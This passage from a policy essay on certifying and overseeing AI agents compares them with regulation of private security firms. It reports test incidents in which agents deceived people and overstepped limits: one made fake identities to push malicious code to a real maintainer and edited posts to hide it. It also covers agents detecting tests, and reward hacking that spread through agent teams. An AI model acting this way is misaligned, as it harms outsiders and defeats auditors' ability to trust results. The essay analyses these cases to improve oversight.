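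More people can go to court, and a new case may test how much weight courts give a voluntary promise. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people with its public statements about safety. If the claim about misleading statements succeeds, a state could hold a company to its published safety policy even though no law required the company to write one.

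### Do codes need a law behind them?

The main argument for soft law is that governments can write and revise it quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its last rules on high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028. Singapore revised its framework for agents four months after launching it. The American agencies published their practices on agent incidents three months after the July test results. Agents change a lot in a few months, so a rule that takes seven years to take full effect may describe products that are no longer sold.

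Supporters also expect voluntary rules to become more binding with use. Schwab and colleagues describe this view as convergence through practice, in which promises become common tests and then market expectations that work much like regulation. Avant made a similar prediction about private security. The Code's history suggests that such convergence happens, but mostly among firms whose clients insist on it.

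When officials can issue a rule quickly, they can also withdraw it quickly. Faveri and colleagues recount that in January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, under which NIST had been writing guidelines. Anyone can also publish a standard, so companies have many to choose from and can pick the ones that suit them.

Critics of self-regulation think the larger problem is verification. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that relying on standards and codes leaves AI companies a lot of discretion, and that industry's part in writing the standards could weaken them. The White House scores and the AI Agent Index support one of the critics' points, that many companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check their promises. The Gujarat experiment suggests that paying for an outside audit would not be enough if the company chose the auditor.

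Yet a binding law does not provide verification by itself. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that supervising agents takes technical expertise and money that governments struggle to find, and that the EU has split enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could slow it down. An underfunded regulator with legal powers may learn less about an agent than a well-funded institute without them. The best argument for a law is that it can require developers to answer questions they could refuse to answer if an institute asked.

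The EU code is meant to combine the benefits of both approaches. The law sets the duty and the penalty, and the code supplies details that experts can revise more easily than parliaments can amend a statute. This fits Richemond-Barak's idea of co-regulation better than the security firms' Code does, because companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the law. But enforcement began four months ago, so it is not yet clear whether the AI Office will use its powers against a company that signs the code and then does little to follow it.

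The arrangement's reach beyond Europe is also uncertain. Schwab and colleagues report that some scholars expect the EU code to become a global baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market would be expensive. Others think companies will sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork.

Schwab and colleagues take the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument as the main sceptical case. Leicht thinks enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile, since most of them are American and the US government resists foreign control of its AI industry. He would have other countries concentrate on how AI is deployed, because governments can more easily reach deployers that work and sell inside their borders. With agents, however, that would put the burden on companies that often know little about how the model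 was trained or tested.

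## What certification could show about an AI agent

Most deployers did not train the model behind their agent, so they have good reason to want a certificate based on how the agent behaves. Security firms' certificates never offered that. An auditor can read a guard's training record and question him about the rules on force, but cannot repeat the Nisour Square shooting with one detail changed to see whether he would still fire.

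An auditor can give an agent the same task a thousand times, or a thousand variations on it, in a simulated network where mistakes hurt nobody. Software can log every command the agent issues, whereas the House committee had to rely on Blackwater's own reports of its shootings. An audit of a security firm is no evidence about the guard it hires next month, but all copies of one version of an agent run on the same model, so tests of a few copies are evidence about the rest.

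The shared model also has a drawback. A badly trained guard endangers people at one gate, but a type of web page that makes one copy of an agent misbehave will probably do the same to every copy that opens it.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

If an agent breaks its rules in a fraction p of its tasks and the test runs are independent, the chance that n runs show no violation is (1 − p)^n. The auditor finds a 95% upper bound on p by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the violation rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. When n is large, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

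After 3,000 test runs without a violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent breaks its rules in no more than 0.1% of tasks. If copies of the agent handle 200,000 tasks a day, that could mean up to 200 violations daily. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one violation a day would take 600,000 runs without a violation.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor would learn little from watching guards. An auditor who rode along on 30 convoys and saw no shots could rule out only that guards fire on more than about 10% of convoys. A firm whose guards fired as often as Blackwater's did in 2007, about once in 33 convoys, would have a 40% chance of passing.

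The formula counts every violation equally, whether the agent sends an unnecessary email or wipes a customer database. For the worst acts, an auditor would therefore want a much lower bound, which requires far more runs. Repeating the same scenarios many times adds little evidence. If an auditor runs 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the agent always acts the same way in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100, and the bound rises to 3%.

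Above all, the calculation assumes that test runs resemble the agent's real work. Suppose an agent always misbehaves in a situation that makes up 1% of its real tasks but never appears in the tests. It would pass even 3 million test runs as well as 3,000. If it then handled 200,000 real tasks a day, it would break its rules in 2,000 of them.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned how hard it is to make a test both realistic and harmless. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. To see what the models could do at their best, it left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet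 traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

In the worst run, an agent built on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when challenged publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no damage from the runs, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

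Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs in total. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and staying within the limits in all nine would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 28%, which is above the rate observed for Mythos 5.

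The runs were not fully independent either. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI partly blames its own set-up. Errors in some task descriptions made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI had not reconsidered open internet access as models grew more capable. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

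### Questioning an agent and watching it

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the decision at AISI to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically condenses the work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

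When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, after about four additions it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

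An auditor who only questioned Mythos 5 might therefore have approved it, much as they might approve a guard who can recite the rules on force. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

### When a model recognises the test

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each exercise, they gave the model a permitted target and recorded whether it attacked outsiders instead, such as the maintainers of open-source software.

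| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
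| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because its reasoning treated the attack as wrong.

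Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to the limits people set, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the drop in attacks to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or test awareness explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

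The 3/n calculation can be badly wrong if an agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. Only about 30 of 3,000 test runs could then reveal a violation, and the chance that none of them would is about one in five. In that case the auditor would report a violation rate of at most 0.1%, while an agent handling 200,000 real tasks a day would be breaking its rules 10,000 times a day.

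Awareness can also distort results the other way. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would not do to real people, so the 32% could be too high. But the attacks still went beyond its instructions, and in July Mythos 5 wrongly described a real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

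More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that the models could not reliably tell from records of real use. In other tests, AISI found that neither Anthropic's Mythos Preview nor its Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised a test. For now, a violation in a test is much stronger evidence than a clean record, so an auditor has better grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one.

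### Agents that see each other's work

Most tests give one agent one task, but deployers increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much that matters in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

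Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When that record showed that a cheating submission had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Catching cheats helped less than an auditor might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but the code stayed in the record and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but when it came afterward, 82% still cheated. Vaid thinks the record may act as permission, and that it also shows agents a method that works.

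The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the same arithmetic as before, its cheating rate in this setting is no more than about 3.5%.

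Even so, a certificate based on tests of Luna working alone would have been wrong by a factor of 13 for Luna working in a team where one cheat had been accepted. Vaid recommends that testers let agents see the graded work of other agents. A certifier could do that with little extra work, but would need to know how the deployer plans to arrange its agents.

### When a certificate should lapse

ICoCA's certificates last three years, which is far too long for an AI agent. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, before release by late September. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while the attack rate fell just as sharply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. A certificate for one version is therefore poor evidence about the next, even when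 both come from the same developer.

An agent can also change while its model stays the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved by a company to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. Its code is the same, but it can now do much more damage. New instructions can matter as much. In Vaid's study, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one added sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not get that sentence.

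Several proposals would have the certificate specify which changes to an agent void it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives each agent's assessment a period of validity and a machine-readable list of events that void it, including a new model, new access and a new arrangement for passing work between agents. These events would be common in ordinary use. If every small fix required a full audit, developers might put off security repairs to keep their certificates.

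The result of one kind of test for AI agents holds only for a fixed set of tools. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) suggests that when the set changes, the auditor first run a smaller check of how far the agent's choices have shifted, and repeat the full test only if the shift is large. DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools used in certified work, has a related rule. A company that changes a tool must requalify it unless it can show that the change does not affect what the certificate relies on. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI rules and finds that none of the current rules states when its claims expire.

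Certification evidence can go out of date even when nobody deliberately changes the agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this evidence decay and attributes it to the agent's accumulating memory, updates to its tools and shifts in its work. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would multiply the certified score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification and λ sets how fast the score falls. If λ halves the score every 30 days, an agent certified at 0.9 would score 0.45 after a month and about 0.11 after three. The paper describes the decline as slow at first and faster later, but an exponential curve falls fastest at the start. The formula is also crude, since it lowers the score even of an agent in stable surroundings, which may not have got any worse. The paper also proposes random spot checks between audits, which would provide evidence of whether the agent had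 in fact got worse.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year and after each major release or serious incident, and using software to monitor an agent's behaviour continuously. This suggests that an agent's certificate should name the model version, tools, standing instructions and any team arrangement. It would lapse when any of these changed, unless a quick retest showed little difference, and would expire after a year in any case.

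### Certifying the company

Certifying an AI company's management system, for example under ISO/IEC 42001, could easily repeat the paperwork problem that the 2018 study of sixteen security firms found. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy on testing agents without learning whether the agents stay within their limits.

But tests of agents alone would miss management failures too. No test of Mythos 5 would have exposed AISI's misworded tasks, open internet access or lack of live monitoring. A good management auditor might have asked who approved the internet access and when they had last reconsidered it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including agents that it uses only internally.

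How much the auditor can see, then, matters more than which standard the company follows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems. While gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, and then a fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for the outside review had improved the company's count before METR reached any conclusion. SIGIR's auditors in Iraq, by contrast, had to work with a database that was missing some of the incidents.

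Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Length | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are mostly true | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
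| 3 | Continuous, over several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with several independent teams | Almost nothing about the company | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought current practice had reached only the first level. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth later that year, if serious investment began soon. The second level, which they want the leading developers to reach first, would fix some of the weaknesses in security firms' audits. Auditors would see internal records, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model in use is the one they examined. That last check matters because a deployer may lie about which model it is running, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. But an auditor at this level could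 still miss something a company set out to hide.

### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may approve them without real scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on which works, but their third level requires someone other than the company to pay. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to try a common fund soon.

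AI auditors have a conflict of interest because they depend on developers for fees and for access to the next model, and a harsh report could lose them both. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it could not examine.

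Audits of AI agents should be easier to check than audits of guards, because a second team can rerun the same version of an agent and see whether it gets a similar result. The second team should also use some scenarios that neither the developer nor the first auditor has seen, because a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them.

The main shortage is of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on independent safety testing of the most advanced AI. Several contributors to their report work for organisations that do such testing and would gain from more demand for it, but the estimate is hard to dispute. The EU code requires signatories to undergo outside evaluation only if they can find qualified evaluators, so a shortage could excuse a developer from having an audit at all.

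## What buyers, complaints and expulsion could do about AI agents

Even a well-tested certificate changes little unless a company loses something by going without it. For private security firms, the loss was usually a contract. *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)* (Buzatu and Siebens, 2024) lists Australia and Canada among the buyers that require ICoCA membership for particular services. It also cites a study by Charlotte Penel and Ulrich Petersohn, which found that the Montreux Document had helped to reduce violence against civilians in Africa. Such statistical support for non-binding rules is rare, but the states that put the document into practice may differ from the rest in other ways that affect violence.

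A few dozen governments, oil companies and mining companies could influence the market for guards in dangerous places. AI agents have millions of customers, many of whom never decided to buy them. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have people using agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. Nobody in those organisations will ask for a certificate. Commercial pressure will have to come from the few very large buyers, or from businesses that many deployers depend on, such as insurers and payment companies.

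### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department used its buying power to make its guarding contractors comply with PSC.1, but in 2026 it used that power to remove limits that an AI developer wanted to keep.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The department vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms for the department always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see directly how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

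In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

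Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

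The government argued that elected officials and the military decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a military that relies on a product faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it.

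Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

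Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

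On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

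The department backed a standard for guards because reckless firms were disrupting American policy in Iraq, and it spent 18 months vetting Anthropic because a careless supplier could leak secrets. In both cases it demanded what protected its own work. It fought Anthropic's limits because it thought they got in the way of that work. State buyers will therefore probably insist on secure and reliable agents, but they are less likely to insist on protection for outsiders when it is a burden to them.

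Article 23 of the security firms' Code forbids members to use a contract or a superior's order as a reason to set aside its rules. A developer that took on a similar duty would sometimes have to refuse its biggest customer, as Anthropic did. If the appeals ruling stands, a company that refuses could lose more than the contract. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

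Civilian purchasing rules have moved in a similar direction, but less far. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, drafted a clause that would have overridden suppliers' safety policies. It would also have given the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for any lawful purpose, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The agency pulled back from that licence in its June redraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

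The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, so it is weak evidence about how a health ministry would buy an agent that books appointments. Such a buyer has little reason to resist a supplier's limits and could ask for test results without giving anything up.

### Insurers and payment companies

One insurer can cover thousands of deployers, including small ones that would not think to ask for a certificate. By charging less to insure certified agents, it could create demand for certification, as embassies did for ICoCA membership.

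Many insurers are instead trying to avoid the risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders haven't checked whether they are still covered. Other policies don't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute, according to a think tank's study described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers like Marsh make money by arranging cover, but policyholders would have the same complaint.

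An insurance exclusion gives a deployer a reason to be careful, because the deployer will have to pay for any damage itself. But a small company may be unable to pay, and then the injured person gets nothing. The exclusion also takes away the insurer's financial reason to ask how the company tested its agent, and no other outside party had one.

Insurers have good reason to be wary of agents that share a model. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of causing $500,000 of damage in any year. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer can plan for about 100 claims a year, or $50 million, because the total will seldom be far from that. If they all run the same model, a single flaw could make every copy fail at once. The average cost is still $50 million a year, but it now comes as one $5 billion bill about once a century, which could bankrupt the insurer.

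The shared model also makes checking cheaper, because one audit of the developer covers many deployers. In the invented example, each deployer's expected loss is $5,000 a year, so an audit that halved the risk would save $2,500 a year per deployer. A $300,000 audit would pay for itself within a year if it covered 120 deployers, but would not be worth the cost for only one. However, an insurer that paid for the audit would also be protecting its rivals' customers, which is another reason to pay for audits from a common fund.

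Some insurers want to watch agents directly. A San Francisco start-up called Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The State Department did something similar in 2008, when it put human agents and cameras in its convoys. An insurer would learn more from such monitoring than from a yearly certificate. Harbor's plan is new, and only a record of claims will show whether the monitoring catches the costly failures.

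Banks, card companies and app stores also have leverage, because many agents can't work without them. Card companies already require shops that take card payments to meet a data security standard, and they could similarly refuse payments from uncertified agents. They would have a clear reason to do so if agents' mistakes left them with disputed payments. They would have much less reason to act against an agent that breaks into a website and buys nothing, and its actions would never pass through their systems.

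Buyers and gatekeepers will probably impose real checks within a few years on agents that handle money, government data or insured business, but other agents, including those that people set up for themselves, may face none.

### Following a complaint from harm to remedy

People hurt by guards often can't tell which firm to blame, and ICoCA has received few complaints from them. People harmed by AI agents will find it even harder to tell who is responsible. The case of the shop owner whose orders an agent deleted can illustrate what happens now and what could happen with better arrangements.

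Suppose the agent belongs to a wholesaler that told it to collect competitors' prices. When the shop's website blocks it, the agent finds an unprotected administration page and deletes 200 orders worth €8,000, mistaking them for test data. The owner's server records show only an internet address belonging to a large cloud company. That company is unlikely to name its customer without a court order, which could cost more than the owner has lost, so at present the complaint would probably go no further.

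An agent identifier would solve this problem for the shop owner. The agent would present a code with each request, and the website could check that the code is genuine. Much of the technology exists. Blycha and colleagues describe products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which organisations can use to identify and manage agents. They propose adding an independent registry that legally ties each agent to an identified person or company. The shop owner could then look up the code and find the wholesaler's name and an address for complaints. The registry would not have to reveal which employee gave the instruction.

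An identifier helps only if agents carry it when they misbehave, but an agent can leave it out or give a false one. In AISI's exercise in July, an agent made fake identities to get its code approved. Websites would therefore have to refuse agents without a valid identifier, but agents that browse like ordinary visitors are hard to spot. The rule would be easier to enforce on the cloud companies that host agents, since they know who pays the bill.

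Once the owner has found the wholesaler, the evidence is in the wholesaler's logs, which record what it told the agent and which commands the agent issued. The wholesaler has a reason to lose or edit these logs, just as some of Blackwater's guards had reasons to write false statements. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. If the wholesaler had to lodge a hash of each day's log with a third party, an expert could later check that nobody had edited the log. A hash can't reveal commands that the wholesaler never recorded, but the developer may have its own record of the session if it hosts the model, and the expert could compare the two.

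The law should also require the wholesaler to answer the owner's letter, which it could otherwise ignore, as most of the security firms ignored Cockayne's. The law could give it 30 days to hand over the relevant part of the log and say whether its agent deleted the orders. If it didn't reply, the court or ombudsman would treat the owner's account as true.

The log might show that nobody told the agent to delete anything. The wholesaler could then blame the developer, or argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did. Blycha and colleagues think the foreseeability argument should fail, because courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and developers and testers have published enough cases of agents exceeding their instructions that deployers ought to know about the risk. They also cite a 2024 Canadian ruling that rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was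 responsible for its own statements.

It would be simplest for the wholesaler to pay the €8,000 and then try to recover it from the developer. The shop owner cannot find out whether a fault lay in the model or in the wholesaler's setup, while the two companies have a contract and the records. But the wholesaler may have done everything right. Blycha and colleagues warn that if deployers had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, with no practical way to manage or insure that risk, its scale would discourage companies from using agents. That is a serious concern while insurers are excluding AI. Still, the shop owner did not choose to use the agent and gets no benefit from it, so it seems fairer for the wholesaler to bear the loss.

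If the wholesaler still refuses, the owner needs someone who can order it to pay, a power ICoCA never had. A small claims court or an ombudsman could do this cheaply, as long as the wholesaler is in a country where the owner can enforce the order.

A complaint about an agent can also prevent more harm than a complaint about a guard. If a guard beats someone, the complaint is evidence about him and perhaps his firm. If one copy of an agent mistakes live orders for test data, other copies may do the same. If that happened to 10,000 shops and only 1% complained, the 100 complaints would be enough to reveal the fault, even if each was minor, provided somebody collects them in one place and the developer has to test what they describe.

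Complaints about AI agents could therefore achieve more than complaints about guards have, but only if agents already have identifiers and logs, and deployers already have a duty to answer complaints. Governments would probably have to require all three, because a deployer that adopted them voluntarily would mostly be making itself easier to sue.

### Withdrawing a certificate

When ICoCA expels a firm, its guards go to work the next morning as usual, unless a client objects. Withdrawing an AI developer's certificate could have a much faster effect, depending on where the model runs:

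| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What withdrawing the developer's certificate does |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The developer, for every customer at once | A great deal, if customers or a regulator insist on the certificate |
| On a customer's closed network | The customer | Whatever that customer decides |
| On other people's computers, from downloaded files | Whoever runs each copy | Nothing, unless someone else makes them care |

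A developer that hosts its own model can retrain it, restrict it or shut it off for everyone. Its customers also have the most to lose from a sudden withdrawal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon designated Claude a security risk in March 2026 but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. If the Pentagon could not give up the model at once, a hospital or a bank would struggle to do so too. A certifier that knew this would hesitate to use its harshest penalty against a large developer. It would need milder ones, such as suspending the certificate for certain tasks or giving customers a fixed time to switch.

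The same dispute involved a model on a closed network. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department had installed it in a national security system. If Anthropic had lost every certificate it held, those copies would not have been affected.

Open-weight models are harder still to control, because their developers publish the files that contain the trained model, and anyone can download, run and further train it. If a certifier found a dangerous fault in such a model, the developer could publish a corrected version but could not recall the old one. The people most likely to keep the faulty version are those who don't care about the fault or want to exploit it.

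A certificate for an agent built on an open-weight model should therefore go to the company that runs it, since that company still has something to lose. The certificate could include a hash of the model's files, so an auditor could check that the company runs the version that passed. Further training would change the hash and void the certificate. Open-weight models are easier to audit in one respect, because anyone can test them without the developer's permission and keep testing old versions for as long as people use them.

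Some companies will never join any scheme, as Wagner never joined ICoCA, so expulsion can't affect them. The Chinese developers missing from the EU code's list of signatories have released models for download. The AI Act still binds them if they put those models on the European market, but it doesn't stop someone in another country from running a downloaded copy. Criminal gangs will not apply for certificates either. Blycha and colleagues also worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves, which might leave no operator to penalise.

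The useful measures against outsiders like these don't depend on membership. They include websites refusing unidentified agents, cloud companies checking their customers, better computer security and policing. Expulsion will work best on large commercial developers, which have the most customers to lose and are probably already the most careful.

### Security firms that use AI

Security firms are also adopting AI themselves. This is a narrower subject than AI agents in general, because it concerns what the existing Code requires when a firm watches people with cameras and drones or uses software to predict what they will do. A guard often still decides how to respond.

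According to ICoCA's *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age*, every member and affiliate advertised at least one service based on information technology in 2024, up from 68.5% two years earlier. The figure is based on the firms' websites, and the measure is loose enough to include tracking vehicles with a phone app. At least 25 firms offered cybersecurity, up from 10. Cost keeps some firms from giving their guards new devices, and guards often work in places with poor electricity or internet access.

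The Code's definition of security services does not mention technology. ICoCA argues that the Code applies anyway, because its list of services is open-ended and already includes surveillance. The definition of a security company also depends on what a company does, whatever it calls itself, so a technology company that sells surveillance would qualify. It is less clear whether the Code covers cybersecurity. ICoCA's members considered adding it to the list in 2021 but postponed the decision for further consultation.

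Lubin, in *AI Broke the Code*, thinks that interpretation is not enough. He makes three proposals:

- The Code should define security services by their effects, so that it also covers companies such as cloud providers and satellite operators whose products shape what happens in a war.
- It should impose duties when companies design a technology. Article 25 asks firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that others don't use their goods and services to violate human rights, but by then the designers have already made thousands of choices that affect what a tool will do.
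- It should spell out which digital rights people have during armed conflict, because the laws of war are mostly silent on privacy and data.

Lubin also suggests that Article 25, which forbids goods and services "derived from" violations, might already justify making a company give up an algorithm that it trained on unlawfully gathered data. He is less persuasive when he writes that the number of participating companies has fallen significantly, which is true only by comparison with the hundreds of firms that signed for free before 2014. ICoCA's membership, including affiliates, grew from 92 firms to 154 between 2022 and 2024.

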